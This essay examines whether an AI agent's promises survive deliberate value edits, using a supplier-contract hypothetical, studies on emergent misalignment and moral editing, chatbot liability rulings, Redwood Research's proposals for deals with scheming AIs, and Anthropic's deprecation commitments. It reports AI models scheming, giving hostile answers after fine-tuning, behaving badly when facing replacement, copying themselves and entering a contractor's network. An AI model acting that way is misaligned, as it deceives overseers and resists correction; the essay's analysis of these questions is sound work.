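Nobody planned Martin's stroke or chose how it would change his values. But a company that runs an AI system can deliberately change what the system favors, often within hours, and may profit from the change. Such a change is a *value edit*. If the system made a commitment before the edit, the people who relied on that commitment will want to know whether it still stands.

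Suppose Alder, a furniture company, uses an AI agent to buy parts. An AI agent is usually a language model connected to tools such as an email account, so it can carry out a task over days or weeks. The agent emails Dana, who owns a small factory, and promises to buy 500 hinges a day for 90 days at $2 each. Dana turns away another customer to make room for the order. On day 30, Alder's engineers fine-tune the agent to give more weight to price. The next morning it cancels the order and starts buying from a rival at $1.80, which will save Alder $6,000 over the remaining 60 days.

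### Ways to edit a system

A language model's behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. When the model runs, it uses the weights to turn text into temporary numbers called activations, and then into a prediction of what text should come next. Engineers can intervene at several points:

- They can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples, such as thousands of purchases in which the cheapest bid wins. One common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on that engineers can take out again.
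- They can work out which weights matter for a particular response and overwrite those directly.
- They can steer the model by adding a pattern to its activations while it runs, for example one that makes its answers more cautious.
- They can give it new instructions, usually in a system prompt, which is text that the model receives before each conversation.

Steering most resembles a dopamine agonist, because engineers can turn it up or down and its effect ends when they stop. Fine-tuning and direct weight edits are more like a lesion, since the change affects every later conversation. But Alder can keep a copy of the old weights and reload it to restore the old model exactly, which a surgeon can't do for a patient's brain. New instructions are closer to a manager telling an employee about a new policy than to a lesion or a drug, because the model processes them together with everything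 else in the prompt, including any record of its promises to Dana.

### What happens when researchers edit values

Alder's engineers meant to change only how the agent responds to prices. Jan Betley and colleagues showed in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that fine-tuning can have much wider effects. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes and not telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 percent of a set of questions unrelated to code, such as recommending that AI enslave humans. The original model almost never did this. The wider change did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, so the bad code alone doesn't explain it. Researchers at OpenAI later found that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples could largely reverse the effect.

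Other edits change less than they seem to. In *CounterMoral*, Ripa and Davies (2026) tried to replace a model's ordinary moral judgments with unusual ones, such as that keeping promises demonstrates "self-rigidity" instead of "reliability". They tested five methods on 1,200 specific judgments, then checked whether each edit still worked when they reworded the action ("keeping promises") or the verb ("demonstrates"). A score of 1 means the model always gave the new judgment.

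| Method | Original wording | Action reworded | Verb reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a single layer | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| LoRA | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| ROME, a direct weight edit | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| SERAC, which sends relevant questions to a second model | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| IKE, which puts examples in the prompt | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

The direct weight edit worked perfectly on the original sentence but usually failed when the action had a different name. It is hard to call that a change of values, because someone who has really come to think of promise-keeping as rigid should think the same of "doing what you said you would do". Fine-tuning did poorly because the version tested was weak, and Betley and colleagues' results show how powerful fine-tuning can be. Ripa and Davies also used GPT2-XL, a model from 2019, and measured how it completed short phrases rather than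 how it behaved as an agent.

Ji (2026), in *Can Weight-Space Programming Alter Learned Ethical Priorities?*, edited how much a promise counts against other considerations. Ji trained small models to choose between two workshops that a community group might run. The models scored each workshop like this:

score = number of people helped + weight of any commitment to run it

After training, an ordinary promise had a weight of about 12 and a formal pledge about 24, so a promised workshop for three people scored 15 and easily beat an unpromised one for six. Ji then lowered the weights to 2.5 and 4.5. The promised workshop now scored 5.5 and lost, though it would still have beaten an unpromised workshop for five.

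Ji repeated this with six separately trained models. They broke ordinary promises in 100 percent of the cases where the edit was supposed to make them do so, up from 8 percent before the edit. For formal pledges, the rate rose from zero to 83 percent. In the remaining cases, the models misread the number of people, for example by confusing it with a room number. When breaking a promise would have helped only one or two more people, the models kept it as often as before. They also identified which workshop had the stronger commitment as accurately as before. In this respect they are a little like EVR, who after his operation could still say what people ought to do.

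In another experiment, Ji made a model process the question "Which option should the group choose?" as if it were "Which option helps more people?" The model then switched to helping the larger group in every test. It now broke promises even to help one extra person, so it had stopped giving promises any weight. Tests with only large differences in group size would not have revealed this.

Ji built these models so that the weight they gave a promise was easy to find and change. Nobody has shown that this is as easy in ordinary language models. The models were also recommending what a group should do about its promise, which is different from keeping a promise they had made themselves.

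Some systems can edit themselves. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, gave six language models an empty system prompt and tools for rewriting it, testing the new version, and either adopting it or declaring that they had finished. Across 54 runs, two Claude models from Anthropic always decided to stop, while GPT-4o did so in 11 percent of its runs. All six models endorsed honesty, clarity and curiosity in the prompts they wrote, and these values survived even when Stroganov extended one GPT-4o run to 101 rounds. This is mildly reassuring for anyone in Dana's position, but Stroganov measured the content of the prompts, not the models' behavior, and a model could still cancel an order with praise for honesty in its prompt.

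### Who made the promise

Dana has an email signed by "Alder Purchasing". Several things might count as its author:

- *The weights.* Thousands of other companies may use the same model. If the weights made the promise, then the agents those companies use made it too, which is absurd. The weights that produced the email also stopped being in use on day 30.
- *A running instance*, meaning one copy of the model handling one conversation. It may have stopped running a minute after sending the email, so it could never have placed 90 days of orders.
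- *A named, persistent agent*, with its own email address, memory and purchasing budget. It can continue from day to day while engineers replace the model behind it.
- *The company*, which owns the agent and pays the bills.

The persistent agent is the most interesting candidate because it lasts long enough to keep a promise. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) describes such an agent's identity as a kind of contract that lists its history, its values, its lasting commitments and who may change any of these. Only an authorized person can create a new version of the contract, so a stranger can't change the agent's name just by asking. By this standard, Alder's engineers were entitled to update the agent's values. That alone didn't entitle them to delete a commitment to Dana, just as a manager's authority to retrain a salesman doesn't include the authority to cancel his customers'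 contracts.

Zhao and Zhao also tested whether agents use the information they have on record. They gave 16 invented identities to three versions of a recent OpenAI model. When they asked directly which identity came immediately before the agent's own, all 48 answers included the right name. When they asked the agent to describe itself in four sentences, including where it came from, only one of 48 answers included that name. The second question was vague, so leaving the name out isn't exactly a failure of memory. But the result suggests that Alder can't protect Dana just by storing a note of the promise, because the agent may not bring it up when it compares prices. The study did not follow any agent through a change of model, the case that would matter most to Dana.

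In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) think the law needs two ways of identifying AI systems. *Thin* identity connects each action by an AI to a human who answers for it. *Thick* identity picks out AI agents themselves, as lasting units with coherent goals. They think thin identity isn't enough, because AIs make many decisions that no human reviews, and the threat of a lawsuit may not lead owners to prevent harm they can't foresee. The law would also have to give the AI a reason to behave, and a penalty does this only if it falls on the right AI. Finding the right AI is difficult when agents can copy themselves, merge and disappear. In their opening example, someone asks an assistant to fix a slow internet connection. The assistant creates 17 copies of itself and consults systems from other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because one of these systems has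 used a defense contractor's network.

They propose a new legal entity, the *algorithmic corporation* or A-corp. Humans would own it, AIs would run it, and it could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. Each A-corp would have a secure digital certificate, and nothing done without it would count as the A-corp's act. The certificate provides thin identity by leading back to the owners. Thick identity is supposed to develop by itself. AIs need money and computing power for almost any goal, so those in charge of an A-corp would have a strong reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals. A-corps that chose badly would lose their resources and disappear.

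If Dana had a contract with an A-corp, the edit on day 30 would be like a change of director, and the A-corp would still owe her the orders. So Arbel and colleagues' proposal would help her, though applying it to her case is an inference. But an A-corp can pay only what it has, and Alder could set one up with very little money. The argument about thick identity also assumes that the AIs in charge protect the A-corp's goals by choosing their partners carefully, which they can't do if a human owner can retrain them overnight.

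Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a community assigns to something because doing so is useful. They deny that we have to discover whether an AI agent is really a person. A community can assign these rights and responsibilities separately, so an AI agent could make contracts and face penalties without having a vote or any claim to be conscious. It would need a stable "address" where others could find it and hold it to its obligations.

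Leibo and colleagues model their proposal on maritime law. A ship can do great damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so courts can arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay the claims against it. They suggest that a court could seize the money or the software of an AI that earns enough to pay for its own servers and outlives its owner. This is sensible for an agent that has no owner. Dana needs it less, because she knows where to find Alder. Seizing the software would also do little for her, because Alder, unlike a shipowner, could run another copy.

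### Whether a language model can promise anything

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, thinks it is a mistake to hold language models morally responsible for anything. His argument is roughly this:

1. Only someone who can make commitments can be morally responsible.
2. To make a commitment, one must have thoughts that mean something to oneself, and be able to regard one's actions as one's own.
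3. Language models can do neither.
4. Therefore language models are not morally responsible.

For premise 2, Keshet compares a thermometer that reads 22°C with a person who sees a dog. A person who thinks they see a dog when there is none is mistaken, but a thermometer that gives the wrong temperature is only malfunctioning, because the number means something to us and nothing to the thermometer. For premise 3, he points out that a language model calculates probabilities for the next piece of text and then samples from them, so the same prompt may produce a promise one time and a refusal another time. Keshet thinks this is randomness rather than choice, and that models that write out their reasoning first are still doing the same thing.

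Sampling shows that variety in a model's answers is no evidence of free choice, but it's less clear that sampling shows anything more. We could describe Dana's brain as cells that fire with certain probabilities, and the description would leave out her commitments without showing that she has none. Keshet needs a reason to think that a similar description of the model leaves nothing out. His main reason is that models learn from patterns in text and have no independent contact with what the words refer to. He thinks models that also process images are still mostly guided by text. Philosophers disagree about how much contact meaning requires, so premise 3 remains disputed.

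Keshet's conclusion is compatible with much of what Arbel and colleagues and Leibo and colleagues propose, because they want to assign legal duties to AI agents for practical reasons, whether or not the agents understand those duties. The conclusion also doesn't help Alder. If the agent can't make promises, then the email was Alder's own promise, sent through a machine, and responsibility stays with people and institutions, as Keshet says it should.

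### The agent after day 30

If Keshet is wrong and the agent can be responsible, the tests for human patients give some guidance. The conclusions are inferences from the human cases, though, and only the point about retained knowledge has experimental support.

Alder could test the agent's control better than any doctor can test a patient's. It could ask the edited agent about Dana's order a thousand times, varying whether it adds that she will sue, that she will have to lay off workers, or that the rival's hinges break. It could also reload the old weights and give both versions the same messages. If the edited agent resumes the order when a lawsuit would cost more than $6,000, it can respond to at least some reasons. It would then be more like Martin, who has kept his self-control but cares about different things, than like the Virginia schoolteacher in the treatment program. Ji's results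 suggest it may still be able to say exactly what it promised.

It is harder to say whether the new values are the agent's own. On Frankfurt's theory they are if the agent endorses them, and fine-tuning could easily produce an agent that says it does. On Mele's view, the agent may have an excuse if it had a capacity to assess and revise its values and the edit bypassed that capacity. After a new instruction, an agent with this capacity might still be able to object that it had already promised to buy from Dana, while fine-tuning might remove the objection. How Alder makes the change could therefore affect how much the agent is to blame, even if the agent cancels the order in both cases.

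The claim that a different agent made the promise is no stronger for the edited AI than it was for the schoolteacher. The agent still has the same memory, suppliers and budget, and most of its dispositions have survived. On a view like Parfit's, it is the same agent. But unlike a patient, an AI can run in its old and new versions at once. If Alder ran both, each would be continuous with the agent that wrote to Dana, just as two people would be continuous with someone who had split. If both inherited the promise in full, Dana could demand orders for 1,000 hinges a day, and if neither did, she could demand none. The sensible answer is that Alder owes her orders for 500 a day, however many copies it runs. This is a good reason to attach commercial promises to an account or a company rather than to a model.

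As with Martin's promise to Helen, an excuse for the agent would not cancel the promise, and neither would a change in the agent's preferences. Only Dana can release Alder from it, for example by agreeing to end the contract early in return for $3,000.

### Why it matters who did the editing

Suppose Martin's wife had wanted to keep the $800 a month and had secretly given him a drug that made him stop caring about Helen. Whatever we thought of Martin, we would not let her keep the money just because he had changed. Alder is in a worse position than she is, because it both benefited from the promise and changed the system that made it.

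If an edit could cancel a promise, Alder's promises would be worth very little. Alder could wait to see what happened to the price of hinges, then hold Dana to $2 if it rose or fine-tune the agent if it fell, so only Dana would be bound. In a similar case under contract law, a homeowner agrees to pay a broker when a sale closes and then deliberately wrecks the sale. Courts will usually make the homeowner pay anyway. Extending this rule to value edits requires a small inference.

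How much we should blame Alder depends partly on its motive. If the old agent had been sending customers' addresses to suppliers and Alder had to retrain it at once, the edit was justified, but Alder should still have checked for open orders and placed Dana's by hand. Alder can't easily claim it didn't know the edit might affect those orders, since researchers have been warning about the side effects of fine-tuning since 2025. It is in much the same position as a patient whose doctor has told her to watch for new urges.

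If a hacker had edited the agent, Alder might not be to blame, but it would still owe Dana the orders, just as George would still owe the bank the money he borrowed while a drug was affecting him. If the change came from the model's developer, Alder could keep its promise and try to recover its costs from the developer. Dana might have more trouble suing the developer herself. In National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentation*, the Canadian lawyer Meghan Bridges says it is an open question whether an AI company owes a duty of care to a consumer it has no contract with.

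### Moffatt and later rulings

The best-known decision about a company's responsibility for its chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that passengers who had already traveled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the date on the ticket. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights and applied in time. Air Canada refused because its policy, which was on another page of its website, did not allow applications after travel.

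Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was just part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on it. Moffatt had no reason to think that one part of the site was less reliable than another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt the $650.88 difference between the fares paid and the reduced fares, plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02.

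In February 2023 an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. Nobody seems to have thought that correcting the chatbot would change what Air Canada owed Moffatt. The tribunal did not discuss this, so its decision isn't a ruling about edits to AI systems, but it would have been very strange for Air Canada to argue that it owed nothing because the chatbot no longer gave that answer.

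The decision has limits. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that Air Canada had carelessly given out false information and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. It did not enforce the chatbot's statement as a contract. Dana's claim is different, because the agent's email was true when sent and she wants Alder to do what it said. *Moffatt* is also a small-claims decision, and it does not bind courts in South Africa, for example. Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha say in *AI chatbots and corporate liability* that no reported case there has tested the point, though they expect South African judges to find the reasoning persuasive.

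Older law may suit Dana better. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v Air Canada*, describes an electronic agent as a tool of the person who uses it, so people can't avoid liability for an action by automating it. He mentions an American case in which a court held the insurer State Farm to a policy renewal that its computer had issued.

A Chinese court reached a different result in January 2026. According to Sixth Tone, a man named Liang asked a chatbot about a university in June 2025, and the chatbot made up a campus. City News Service's *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000, court says it doesn't have to pay* reports that when he objected, the chatbot promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and advised him to sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan and lost. The court said that an AI has no civil status and can't make a binding declaration, and that the developer had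 not authorized the chatbot to make one on the company's behalf. Gowling WLG's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case* reports that neither side appealed, so the judgment is final.

The two decisions conflict less than they seem to. Neither treats the chatbot as capable of owing anything itself, but they differ over whether the company should be responsible for what the chatbot said. Air Canada had put its chatbot on its website to tell customers about its fares, and the answer was believable. Nobody had asked the Chinese chatbot to offer compensation, and few people would rely on its offer of 100,000 yuan when it had just made up a campus.

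In such cases, lawyers often ask whether the agent had authority. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* explains that an agent has actual authority to do what its principal told it to do, and apparent authority when the principal's conduct leads a reasonable customer to rely on it. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* adds that a company may be liable even without authority, for example because it misled someone. Dana has a strong case on any of these grounds. Alder gave its agent the job of ordering parts, paid her for a month, and let her plan around the rest. If the agent had promised to buy her factory, Alder could reasonably say she should have checked.

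### Deals with AI systems

Some researchers want to make agreements with AI systems to reduce the danger they pose. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, is concerned about *schemers*, AIs that secretly pursue goals their developers never intended. An early schemer may be too weak to take over, and may expect a newer model to replace it. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes paying such an AI to reveal its real goals, stop sabotaging research, and help make later systems safe.

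Because an AI can't sue if the company doesn't pay, the company would give the money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. Most of the money would stay there until better tools for reading an AI's motives could show whether it had kept its side of the deal. The trustees would also make sure someone stored the AI's weights and a record of what it did.

The proposal deals with later retraining only indirectly. The company would inform the AI about the deal in other conversations by training it on documents about the deal or putting a summary in its prompt. The investigation would look back at what the AI did, so the AI could still receive a payment it had earned before a later edit. It is less clear what happens if the company retrains the AI for an unrelated reason and the AI then stops cooperating. By analogy with Alder, the company shouldn't be able to keep the money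 by causing the breach.

Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* considers how a company could make its offers believable when researchers constantly test AIs with invented situations. It suggests that companies never lie to AIs about deals, use a special phrase only when telling the truth, and compensate AIs that suffer for having helped. It also imagines telling one copy of an AI that another copy has agreed to a deal, and asking it to follow through because the two copies share the same goals. A value edit weakens this argument, since the edited copy may not share those goals. A company that relies on it should avoid changing the AI's values during the deal, or renegotiate if it does.

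*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, is much more pessimistic. The website accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. On this view, people keep promises partly because evolution gave them a sense of honor, which was useful among neighbors who dealt with each other repeatedly. Training is unlikely to produce the same thing in an AI. A superintelligence would also have no practical reason to keep its word, because nobody could punish it.

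The website also argues that it wouldn't help if some AIs could bind themselves, because people can't tell which ones have done so. It compares them to used cars. Suppose a working car is worth $10,000 to you, a broken one nothing, and the dealer wants $8,000. Buying makes sense only if the car has more than an 80 percent chance of working, and a dealer who knows you can't tell the difference will bring out the broken ones.

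Redwood Research would accept much of this, since its proposal is for AIs with less than a 1 percent chance of ending up with significant control over the future. The website allows that weaker AIs may keep deals. They disagree mainly about what happens when a weak AI becomes a strong one. The website says we should think of the smarter version as "a different person" whom the weaker one can't necessarily bind, and notes that few adults feel bound by promises they made at four.

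That comparison is weaker than it seems. The main reason we don't hold adults to promises they made at age four is that four-year-olds don't understand what they are promising. Someone who borrows money at 30 still owes it at 50, however much wiser he has become. So if the weaker AI understood the deal, its growth doesn't obviously cancel the deal. The website's main point still holds, because it is a prediction about what a superintelligence would do, and a debtor who can't be made to pay may not pay even if he owes the money.

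### Commitments made to a system

Companies can also make commitments about how they will treat their models. *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits Anthropic to keeping the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also commits Anthropic to interviewing each model before retirement about its development and use, and recording any preferences it has about future models. Anthropic does not promise to act on these preferences, but it responded to some of them after a trial with Claude Sonnet 3.6, for example by publishing advice for users who had become attached to a particular model.

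Anthropic gives several reasons. In fictional tests, some Claude models behaved badly when they faced replacement and had no other way to object. Users and researchers may also want old models back. The company's most speculative reason is that the models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

A commitment of this kind can bind Anthropic even if a model can't make promises, just as people can owe something to a baby who owes them nothing. Even if models can't be owed anything, Anthropic has made a public statement that its users can hold it to. Redwood Research's deals require more from the AI because both sides take on obligations.

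Editing causes a different problem here, because it can change the party with the power to release the company from its promise. Suppose a company promised a model that it would keep the model's weights, then fine-tuned the model until it said it didn't mind if the company deleted them. That would be a poor release, because the company would have produced the consent itself. Parfit's young Russian, by contrast, asked his wife in advance not to trust his later self. The company would do better to ask the version it made the promise to, which requires having kept that version's weights so it can be reloaded.
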